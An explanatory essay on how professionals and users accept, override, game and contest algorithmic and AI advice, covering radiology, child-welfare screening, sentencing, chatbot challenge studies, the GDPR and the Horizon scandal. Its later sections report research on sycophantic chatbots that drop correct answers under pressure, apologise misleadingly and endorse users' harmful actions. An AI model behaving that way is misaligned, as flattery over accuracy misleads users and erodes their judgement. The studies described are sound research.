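The phrases "can I" and "may I" were typical of users who submitted to the AI, but their meaning depends on the question. A user who asks "Can I take ibuprofen with these tablets?" wants a fact and needs to know only whether the chatbot is likely to be right. A user who asks "Can I go out tonight?" may be asking for permission, which makes sense only if the chatbot is entitled to give or refuse it.

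People can find advice credible and still object to getting it from a machine. Participants in *In AI We Trust?* (2019) considered decisions such as criminal sentencing, made by either a person or an AI. Some welcomed the AI's lack of emotion because a judge's feelings might make a sentence too harsh or too lenient. Others thought sentencing required compassion. One participant said an AI could not make a moral decision, "no matter how good the data input into it".

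That remark could still reflect doubt about credibility if the participant thought a system without feelings would reach the wrong verdicts. A researcher could find out by asking whether the participant would still object to an AI that always gave the same sentence as the best human judge. Someone who says yes is objecting to the machine's role, so evidence of its accuracy would not answer the objection.

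Milella and Cabitza (2026) looked for both kinds of judgement in a survey of 610 people, reported in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*. They use "algority" to mean the perceived legitimacy of AI as a source of knowledge over human judgement. Their scenarios included criminal justice and job matching. Trust in automation was the main factor associated with willingness to defer to AI, but moral attitudes also affected willingness in ethically sensitive cases. This fits the distinction between credibility and appropriateness, although answers about imagined cases don't show what people would do in real ones.

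The same distinction may help explain why, in Meincke and colleagues' experiment on ethical advice, more people found the AI's answer useful than said they would prefer advice from an AI. When people are asked whose advice they would prefer, they may also consider who ought to give it.

People may also consider an AI competent but object to its use. The students in the think-aloud interviews, by contrast, doubted the AI's competence but thought it suitable for questions they were ashamed of. They might have felt differently if a lecturer had used the same AI to mark their work. *Balancing efficiency and legitimacy* examined when academics' use of generative AI in assessment threatens their legitimacy. It drew on written reflections and interviews from 14 graduate students, who thought that academics should use AI as a tool. A student could agree with every comment an AI made on her thesis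 and still think her supervisor should have read it.

Changing the machine's role can make its advice more acceptable without making it more accurate. In the sentencing scenarios, one participant welcomed a human judge having input from an AI because it would reduce the influence of emotion. Using the system only to advise the judge would meet the objection of those who think a person must pass sentence. It would not satisfy those who want AI kept out of sentencing altogether, and the judge would still have to decide how much weight to give the advice.

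## How professionals accept, override and work around advice

A judge who sees a risk score before sentencing can accept or override it, but remains responsible for the sentence. Radiologists and child-protection workers are also responsible for the decisions they make with an algorithm's advice. These professionals often know things about a case that are missing from the algorithm's data.

Most field research on these professionals concerns older tools. The court and child-welfare tools were statistical models that turned records into a score, and the hospital programs each analysed one kind of image. Professionals couldn't discuss a case with these tools, as a doctor now can with a chatbot, so the findings may not apply to chatbots.

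### Radiologists in three departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months of fieldwork, begun in 2019, with 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. In three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion of a scan and then clicked to see an AI program's result, which came without an explanation. The result usually differed from the radiologist's conclusion in all three departments, but only the lung specialists regularly changed their diagnoses because of it.

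Lung specialists search CT scans for nodules, small spots that may be cancerous. When a program circled a spot they hadn't noticed, they zoomed in, adjusted the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring images and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist examined three such spots, accepted two as nodules and rejected the third. In Arendt's terms this is closer to persuasion than to authority, because the program drew his attention to the spots and he judged the evidence himself.

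Breast specialists each evaluated more than 100 patients a day, at under three minutes a case, so one extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to their day. Their program marked many harmless calcium deposits, and they dismissed most of its marks after a quick look. They also weren't reassured when the program left a worrying spot unmarked. One said she couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the program hadn't marked the spot.

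The third department assessed bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured. Radiologists compared an X-ray of the child's hand with textbook images for each year of age. The program gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, and the radiologists couldn't see how it had reached such a precise figure. They had no further images to consult, so they looked at the same X-ray again and usually kept their first answer.

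The lung and breast specialists had plenty of other information, including symptoms, medical history and earlier scans. One breast radiologist recommended a biopsy of a mostly harmless-looking spot because the patient had just learned she was at increased genetic risk. The bone-age radiologists had little beyond the X-ray and the child's age and sex, so they had the weakest case for overriding the program based on information it didn't have.

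They may not have lost much by doing so. In published tests, the bone-age program agreed with radiologists in more than 95 percent of cases about whether a child's development was normal. At this hospital the program's bone age differed from the radiologist's in most cases, but a child whom the radiologist places at eight or nine and the program at nearly ten may be within the normal range on either estimate.

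Nobody knows whether overriding the programs helped patients, because the hospital had no full record of their later health. One woman returned for more images because a radiologist had worried about a spot that the program hadn't marked, and a second radiologist judged the spot benign. Following the program might have spared her the visit, but even that is uncertain without long-term follow-up.

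Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists investigate a program's results when it can reduce their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have rich images to examine. The lung specialists were also short of time, but they thought the program was worth the extra minutes. Because the departments differed in several ways, the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. It also doesn't show that radiologists dislike advice from machines in particular. *Advice taking in medical decision making*, a research review (Kostopoulou, 2026), reports that clinicians often prefer their own judgement to statistical algorithms, but that people in general discount advice from others. According to the review, no study has directly compared clinicians' preference for human and algorithmic advice.

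### Doctors' judgement combined with AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions about chest X-rays and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

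When the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own opinions, they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their opinions, although the same shadow could lead both to wrongly report disease. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

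RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separating the two roles. Rajpurkar, who also has a company in the field, told Radiology Today that the evidence about doctors' biases comes from fairly narrow tools, and that the results might differ for systems able to detect many conditions at once. Knowable Magazine describes current AI as matching or exceeding radiologists' performance. If so, a doctor now needs stronger private information to justify an override than she did in 2019.

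Language models can advise doctors on a whole case. In the randomised trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients described in written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual resources, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so any changes or additions they made to its answers had no detectable effect on scores.

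The doctors and GPT-4 worked from the same written descriptions, so the doctors couldn't benefit from seeing that a patient was confused or knowing that he wouldn't take his tablets. The trial therefore doesn't show that doctors add nothing when they treat real patients. It also tested GPT-4, and today's models are considerably stronger.

### Call screeners and a miscalculated score

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate the family and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The first version used county records to estimate how likely the children were to be reported again or placed in foster care within two years. If the foster-care score was 18 or higher, the software labelled the report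 a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

A technical fault then entered some of the families' data as zero, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. No ethics board would have allowed researchers to introduce such errors deliberately. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones calculated later.

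Workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among reports whose corrected score met the mandatory threshold. They didn't follow it blindly, though. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the software labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those labelled mandatory because of the fault.

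Departing from scores that were too low seems to have helped. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose score should have been higher and to 15 percent of the others. The caseworkers who visit families don't see the score, so it probably didn't influence what they found.

This is good evidence that trained people can catch a computer's data errors, but weaker evidence that they can predict a child's future better than a tool that is working correctly. The workers could open the same records and see a family history that the software had entered as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and people who have always had a score might be less likely to check it. The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high, and their corrections were clear only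 at the top of the scale.

### Workers' reasons for departing from the score

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records listed a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the tool gave a low score because its data didn't show that a relative who raised concern was visiting. In both cases, the prediction left out specific facts, as in the broken-leg example.

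Workers also departed from the score because of how they interpreted past reports. They described "retaliation reports", in which parents fighting over custody repeatedly report each other. Past reports raise the score, so a bitter dispute can make a safe child look endangered. A worker who has talked to the callers may recognise this, but she may also dismiss a genuine report because she has heard so many false ones.

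The tool also had a different purpose from the workers' own assessments. It estimated what might happen over two years, while the workers mainly asked whether the child was safe now. A supervisor gave the example of a teenager reported only for missing school, who might have a high score because of years of contact with public services. She could accept the prediction and still override the tool because she saw no reason to investigate.

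Most workers knew little about how the tool calculated its scores, because its designers feared that workers who knew more would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. The workers tried to figure it out by guessing scores before they appeared, and by leaving a relative out of the calculation to see what changed. Many of their conclusions were right, but some weren't. For example, they thought that larger families got higher scores, but having more children actually lowered the score. A screener who discounted a high score because the family had five children would be correcting for a bias that the tool didn't have.

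### Racial disparities with and without workers

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. After the county supplied better data, the researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the corrected shares of children whose reports led to an investigation, or would have under the hypothetical policy.

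| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap in the workers' decisions was less than half the size of the one the tool would have produced. But it was almost the same as before the tool was introduced, so the workers mostly prevented the tool from widening it. The hypothetical policy would also have led to many more investigations than the agency carried out. That difference probably doesn't explain the workers' smaller gap, since in the original analysis their gap was smaller at every cut-off the researchers tried from 10 to 20.

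Seven of the 13 workers the researchers interviewed said they didn't base decisions on a family's race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Some workers, though, consciously allowed for bias in who gets reported. Nine thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's contact with welfare, public health services and the courts, which is more common among Black families. One caseworker wanted to close a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, which made an investigation pointless.

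A smaller gap is not necessarily a better result, because children in one group may need help more often. The accuracy comparison reversed when the data were corrected. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent, but the corrected figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for the workers. The researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child was later reported again or removed from home, but investigating a family can affect whether either happens. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about whether the tool or the workers were more accurate.

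### A randomised trial in Colorado

A trial in another county provides better evidence on whether such tools help children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned 4,681 children in Colorado to two groups. The teams deciding whether to investigate could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal to foster care, but only for children in one of the groups. Using the score was voluntary, and the teams recorded it in at least 73 percent of decisions where it was available.

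Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also averaged 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect. This difference was small and only just statistically significant. But a few very badly harmed children account for much of the harm, and the proportion in the worst 1 percent fell by more than half.

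The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating children with high scores more often. The score summarised history they could already look up, and it left out the new allegation. Their notes suggest they spent more of the discussion on matters such as what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills think the teams were also considering how much good an investigation would do, which isn't the same as how much danger a child is in. For example, a family that an investigator visited last month may be at high risk but gain little from another visit.

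The advice therefore seems to have improved decisions mainly by changing what people looked at, rather than by getting them to defer to the score. Counting only how often teams followed the score would not have shown this benefit. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they couldn't test this directly because the law didn't allow them to try an algorithm without human oversight.

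Colorado's workers knew what data the score used and discussed each case as a team. Allegheny's workers knew much less about their tool and needed approval to close the highest-scoring reports. These differences could affect how well people use advice, but no trial has varied them one at a time.

### Judges and court staff

A judge can hear from the defendant and both lawyers, while a risk score is usually based on a few facts such as age and criminal record. The judge also has to consider how much punishment a person deserves, which a prediction of future crime doesn't measure.

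Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores in sentencing. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend and therefore get higher scores. Suppose a man of 19 and a man of 45 commit the same theft. The younger man's age raises his score, but a judge may think it makes him less to blame. Leniency towards him is a mistake if the only aim of sentencing is to prevent crime, but it may be right if sentences should also reflect blame. In that case, a low rate of agreement with the score doesn't show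 that the judge predicts badly.

Other departures from advice are harder to defend. In Alex Albright's study of Kentucky bail decisions, as summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the tool more. According to Cheng and colleagues, the resulting decisions were more racially unequal than either the tool's recommendations or the judges' decisions before they had the tool.

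Discretion thus seems to have limited a racial gap in Pennsylvania and widened one in Kentucky. So a right to override can't guarantee fairness by itself, because its effect depends on when people use it. The contrast doesn't show that social workers are fairer than judges, since the people and the decisions were different.

Some court staff neither follow a risk score nor openly override it. For *Algorithms in Practice*, Christin (2017) observed people at work in criminal courts and online newsrooms, and found a gap in both between what algorithms were supposed to do and how people used them. Court staff ignored risk scores, criticised them openly or gamed them by adjusting the information they entered.

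Records of overrides can understate how often professionals disagree with a tool, because some professionals change the inputs to get the rating they want. Suppose a probation officer thinks a defendant is a moderate risk, but the tool rates him as high. If she changes "casual work" to "employed" and the rating drops to moderate, she can then follow it, and the file will show that she agreed with the tool. Something similar may have happened in Allegheny County, where one worker told Kawakami and colleagues about holding back when entering allegations that might unfairly raise a score.

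### Accountability for following and for overriding

Accountability can make a professional more likely to follow advice or less likely to, depending on which mistakes other people blame her for. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a probability *q* that a recommendation is wrong. Let *F* be the blame she expects for following a wrong recommendation and *D* the blame for departing from a right one. If she wants to minimise blame, she should override when

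*qF* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or *q* > *D* / (*D* + *F*).

If a professional would be blamed equally for following a wrong recommendation and for overriding a correct one, she overrides when she thinks the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. This is also the rule for maximising accuracy on a question with two possible answers. If relying on the recommendation reduces her blame, so that following a wrong one brings 5 units of blame and overriding a correct one brings 20, she will override only if she is more than 80 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong. The threshold rises to 84 percent if she must also justify an override in writing and minds that effort as much as 1 unit of blame. If the two amounts of blame are reversed and she doesn't have to write a justification, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

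Some practices in Allegheny County raised the threshold for overriding the tool. Supervisors who closed a report labelled for mandatory investigation had to explain why in writing, and an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the label. Nobody had told the workers how many overrides were too many, but some believed they had exceeded a limit in certain months. One said "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted they occasionally ordered an investigation against their own judgement.

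The designers had intended the written explanation to make workers reflect, but workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Requiring a justification can still be useful if it makes someone with a vague hunch look for a reason, but it may also discourage a worker who has a good reason and little time. Either effect could lower the override rate, as could an improvement in the tool, so a falling rate alone doesn't show which of these happened.

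The same workers had to answer to the colleagues who carried out the investigations that the score prompted. Caseworkers complained to one supervisor about investigations that seemed unnecessary, and she couldn't easily explain them because the caseworkers hadn't seen the score. She closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. An investigation also intrudes on the family, even when it finds nothing.

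At the hospital, accountability had the opposite effect. A lung radiologist said the AI wouldn't make her look less closely at a scan, because "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to account for their decisions were less prone to automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of automated advice. The effect depends on whether doctors are accountable for the patient's diagnosis, which gives them a reason to check the advice, or for their override rate, which gives them a reason to follow it.

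Professionals may also have to defend themselves to the people they serve. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State-led experiment in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed.

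Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the assistant agreed. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. These effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex relatively human-like. Disagreement increased perceived uncertainty especially strongly among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans, as the machine heuristic would suggest.

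The doctor was a chatbot whom participants had just met, so a patient who has known her doctor for ten years might react differently. The experiment measured impressions of the doctor, and participants had no way of knowing whether the doctor or the assistant was right. The experiment still suggests that a doctor who overrides an AI in front of a patient may lose credibility even when she has good grounds. She could avoid this by agreeing with the AI or not consulting it, but neither choice necessarily helps the patient.

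The researchers recommend explaining to the patient why the AI's advice differs from the doctor's. She might say that the AI's data came mostly from white Western patients and may not apply to him. They also suggest a softer approach, in which she says one of her tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring. That may protect her credibility, but the patient won't learn that the AI's advice differed from hers, which he might want to know before he decides on treatment.

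## How users contest advice

Users can override advice without telling anyone, but contesting it means raising an objection. This is easy with a chatbot, which replies to a typed objection in seconds, though the reply may reveal little about whether the advice was right. Someone who contests a credit score or computer evidence in court has to persuade an organisation, often without seeing its records.

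### What a challenge can target

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Alnasser and colleagues, in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, divide the objections she could make into six types. The table adds invented examples and what is needed to answer each objection.

| Type of challenge | Target | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
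| Factual correction | The claim | "That's wrong." | The correct fact, from a reliable source |
| Evidence | The grounds for the claim | "What is that based on?" | A source that supports it |
| Competence | The adviser's ability | "You don't understand drug interactions." | A good record on such questions |
| Established knowledge | Agreement with accepted views | "That contradicts the usual guidance." | The guidance itself |
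| Role | The right to advise | "You shouldn't be giving medical advice." | A reason why it may advise her |
| Accountability | Possible harm | "Someone could get hurt." | Evidence about the risk, and someone who answers for it |

Challenges about role are about whether the advice is appropriate, so a perfect record would not settle them. The other types of challenge are mostly about whether the advice is credible, though a warning about harm is also about who is responsible.

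The types come from conversation analysis, the study of how people use their turns in a conversation to agree, object, apologise and so on. Conversation analysts treat authority as something speakers settle turn by turn. The sociologist John Heritage separates a speaker's epistemic status (her access to some knowledge or her right to it) from her epistemic stance (how certain she sounds). Disagreement tends to arise when someone sounds certain about something the other person regards as hers to know.

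If a chatbot tells a woman that her headaches come from stress, she may challenge its status by replying that it can't know how she has been feeling. If it then writes "possibly" and asks how she has been sleeping, it weakens its stance and leaves the matter to her. Shirky described how a group gives a source authority before any particular user consults it. The user and the source can then adjust that authority within a few lines, as conversation analysis describes.

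### Fourteen models and 32,340 replies

Alnasser and colleagues tested how language models respond to simulated challenges. They prepared 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. They used three types of challenge for the factual questions, three for the explanations and five for the advice. Each challenge had a mild, a medium and a strong wording, which made 2,310 scenarios in total. The researchers ran all of them on 14 models and had one of those models, Llama 3.3 70B, classify the 32,340 replies.

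| What the reply did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Validated the user, for example with praise or an apology | 85% |
| Openly resisted the challenge | 2% |
| Kept the original claim | 65% |
| Softened the claim | 18% |
| Dropped the claim | 15% |
| Replaced the claim with a different one | 1.5% |

Most replies sounded agreeable, and most kept the original claim. One reply to a challenge over whether the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 agreed with the objection, apologised for the error and gave 1989 again. A third of all replies contained an apology, and 59 percent of those kept the original claim, compared with 68 percent of replies without one. An apology is therefore weak evidence that the answer has changed, and a user who reads only the first line may mistake the reply for a correction.

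In 28 percent of replies about advice, the model deferred to an outside expert or source. The share was 57 percent for health advice, 49 percent for legal advice and 33 percent for financial advice, but only about 14 percent for politics and religion. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that models refer people elsewhere when there is an obvious professional to name. No single profession handles political or religious advice, though it can matter just as much.

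The models differed greatly in how often they dropped a claim. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8 percent of replies and DeepSeek 7B, a small older model, in 40 percent. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a Qwen model of about the same size as DeepSeek 7B did so in only 1.8 percent. The same objection could also have opposite effects on different models. After a factual correction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often than usual, while DeepSeek 7B did so 25 points less often.

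These results describe how models respond to templated objections. The templates were used regardless of whether the answer was right. About 96 percent of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so keeping the claim was nearly always the right response when those answers were challenged. Advice has no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether sending people to a doctor was prudent or evasive. Each conversation also contained only one objection, and companies have since released newer models.

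### When real users object

Users push back more often when an assistant disagrees with them than when it agrees. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT from April 2023 to July 2025. In some, the assistant had clearly disagreed with a position the user had stated, and in others it had endorsed one. Among users who wrote back, 20.5 percent pushed back after the assistant disagreed and 8.2 percent after it agreed.

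Huang also had an AI model judge whether the assistant's position was correct and a GPT-based model play the user in the same conversations. The table shows how often each pushed back.

| The assistant | Its position | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | Right | 19% | 21% |
| Disagreed with the user | Wrong | 24% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user | Right | 7% | 16% |
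| Agreed with the user | Wrong | 12% | 58% |

Real users responded mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while simulated users responded more to whether it was correct. In one conversation, the assistant had endorsed a user's mistaken argument that nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user refuted it, even though it was supposed to hold that position. Other simulators responded to disagreement more like real users did.

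People may notice errors more often than the table suggests. A second AI model judged a smaller sample of the disagreements, and real users had pushed back against 27 percent of those it judged wrong and 14 percent of those it judged right. The record also omits anyone who gave up and closed the window, which users did slightly more often after the assistant disagreed with them.

Even so, a company that waits for complaints will miss many mistakes. When the assistant agreed with a user's wrong position, about 88 percent of the users who replied raised no objection, since they had little reason to dispute their own view.

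### Why pushing back is a poor test

A user who cannot check an answer may ask, "Are you sure?" Alnasser and colleagues summarise an experiment, reported by Laban and colleagues in 2024, in which models reversed about 46 percent of their answers after this question and their accuracy fell by 17 percent on average. The models changed correct answers even though the question gave them no new information.

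Newer models are less likely to give way when users press them. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies in scenes where a user insists, begs, flatters or grieves. A model gave way if it abandoned a correct fact, wrote a document it should have refused to write, or encouraged a plan that would cost the user money. More capable models gave way less often, with a correlation of −0.64 in one set of scenes and −0.69 in the other.

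Holding firm was right in those scenes, but a user doesn't know whether she is in one. Suppose three chatbots each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user asks "Are you sure?" after each answer.

| The chatbot | Right answers it keeps | Wrong answers it keeps | Chance that a kept answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| Changes half its answers at random | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% |
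| Changes mostly its wrong answers | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 90% |

A user who challenges a chatbot's answer learns something from the response only if the chatbot changes mostly its wrong answers. She learns nothing from a chatbot that is as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, whether it seems stubborn or open to correction. A single conversation won't tell her which kind she is using.

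Whether a model gives way can also depend on how the user phrases the objection. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports tests of 12 ways of applying pressure to three small models. On average, the models gave way 13 to 29 percentage points less often than with the researchers' standard wording. For one model, the rate ranged from 22 points below the standard wording's to 8 points above it, depending on the wording. Two users with the same doubt could therefore get different answers because one wrote more forcefully.

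Someone who keeps objecting until a chatbot agrees has learned only that repeated objections can change its answer. She may still feel that she has won an argument with a well-informed opponent, and may hold her original view more confidently than before.

### Agreement and its effects on users

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it favours agreeable answers over accurate ones. Examples include giving way to a user's objection and praising her plan before she has any reason to object. According to earlier research cited by Alnasser and colleagues, sycophancy comes partly from training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

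Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how AI that agrees with its users affects them in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In their experiments, people who consulted a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These people also rated the AI's answers better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

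These effects make sycophancy hard for users to correct. If a man describes a quarrel with his brother and reads that he did nothing wrong, he has no disagreement to investigate. He is also likely to rate the answer highly, as participants in the donation experiment thought better of advisors who endorsed their plans. Training the next model on such ratings may reward the same behaviour again. It would be better to measure whether the advice helped, but this might require information from the brother.

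### Challenges that bring in evidence

A challenge is informative if right and wrong advice would tend to lead to different replies. Asking for a source can meet this condition. If ibuprofen is safe with the woman's tablets, a leaflet or hospital page should say so, and she can read it. If the advice is wrong, a supporting page will be harder to find.

A reply that merely sounds well supported is not an adequate answer to a challenge. In the experiment by Alnasser and colleagues, 56 percent of replies offered reasoning and only 12 percent named a source, although the models had no access to web search. When a challenge asked about the grounds for the advice, the models kept their advice about 9 percentage points more often than average, but this isn't evidence that the grounds were good.

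A user can also test the advice by supplying a new fact, such as that she has kidney disease. This gives the chatbot a reason to change its advice, and she can see whether the new answer takes the disease into account. Writing "I don't think that's safe" is less useful because it gives her opinion but no information about her case. She can also start a new conversation and mention the kidney disease in her first question, without hinting at the answer she expects, so that neither the earlier advice nor her opinion influences the reply.

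Objecting to a chatbot's competence or its right to advise can change its reply, even if the objection contains no evidence against the advice. Challenges to the right to advise made models keep their advice about 7 percentage points less often than average. In one scenario, a model had suggested painkillers such as ibuprofen for frequent migraines. After the challenge, it apologised, wrote that it was not authorised to give medical advice and recommended a healthcare professional, although the objection had not shown that the suggestion was wrong. The referral may still be useful, because a pharmacist can look at the patient's records and is responsible for the advice she gives.

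### Losing confidence after rejecting advice

People who reject advice may keep their answer and still become less sure of it. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems*. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player, predicted how much that player had given, and rated their own confidence. They then saw an estimate labeled as coming from an AI, which the researchers had deliberately set above or below their prediction. Confidence fell after the advice, most of all among people who rejected it.

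Some loss of confidence is reasonable, because disagreement is evidence that the user may be wrong. In the earlier example of a user who is right 70 percent of the time and a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, the user's answer has only a 21 percent chance of being right when the two disagree. Even if the machine were no more accurate than she is, disagreement would lower her chance of being right from 70 to 50 percent. It makes sense for someone who rejects the advice to lose more confidence than someone who adopts it, because the person who rejects it keeps an answer that conflicts with the machine's.

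In this experiment, however, the advice was worthless because no algorithm had analysed the conversations. Participants lost confidence because of a label and a number that the researchers had picked to contradict them. They couldn't have known this, so they weren't being irrational, but a bad system with an impressive name could have the same effect.

People who rejected the advice probably started with higher confidence, which may also explain why their confidence fell further. Someone who starts at 9 out of 10 has more room to fall than someone who starts at 4. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 14 percent of the confident ones moved towards the advice, compared with 48 percent of the less confident. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much confidence would have fallen anyway when people rated themselves a second time.

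A person who has begun to doubt her own judgement may also be less inclined to complain. The experiment didn't test this, but it would matter when a complaint against a bank or a prosecutor takes months.

### Credit scores under the GDPR

Arguing with a chatbot affects only that conversation, but a customer whose bank has refused her a loan needs to reach somebody who can change the decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view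 and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to exclude automated advice, since a human makes the final choice. For example, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay and sends it to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that the lender made the decision and that SCHUFA only supplied information.

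The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The EU court was also concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty under Article 22.

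The ruling makes the legal line between advice and decision depend on how people use the output, whatever its supplier calls it. This is sensible because a loan officer who always follows the score adds nothing that an applicant could appeal to. But it requires courts to measure reliance, and agreement alone is a poor measure. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them after reading the applications without the score, the score changed only a few decisions. If they would have refused only 40, the score changed more than half. A court would need to know what the staff would have done without the score, which a bank's files rarely show.

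### The English presumption about computers

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. The Ministry of Justice describes the history of this presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A 1984 law required anyone using a computer-produced document in evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

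The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Faults in the software produced false evidence, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, the people who run local branches. Suppose Horizon shows a £5,000 shortfall at a branch whose subpostmaster knows she took nothing. Only she knows this, and it doesn't help the court find the fault. To raise doubt about the software, she needs error logs and reports from other branches, which the Post Office holds.

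In *Computer says guilty*, Green (2023) argues that a presumption starts to cause injustice when it is unrealistic or cannot realistically be rebutted. The second danger is more obvious here. According to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, a defendant is unlikely to get the evidence she needs without access to the system. In that respect she is worse off than a chatbot user, who can at least look for a source elsewhere.

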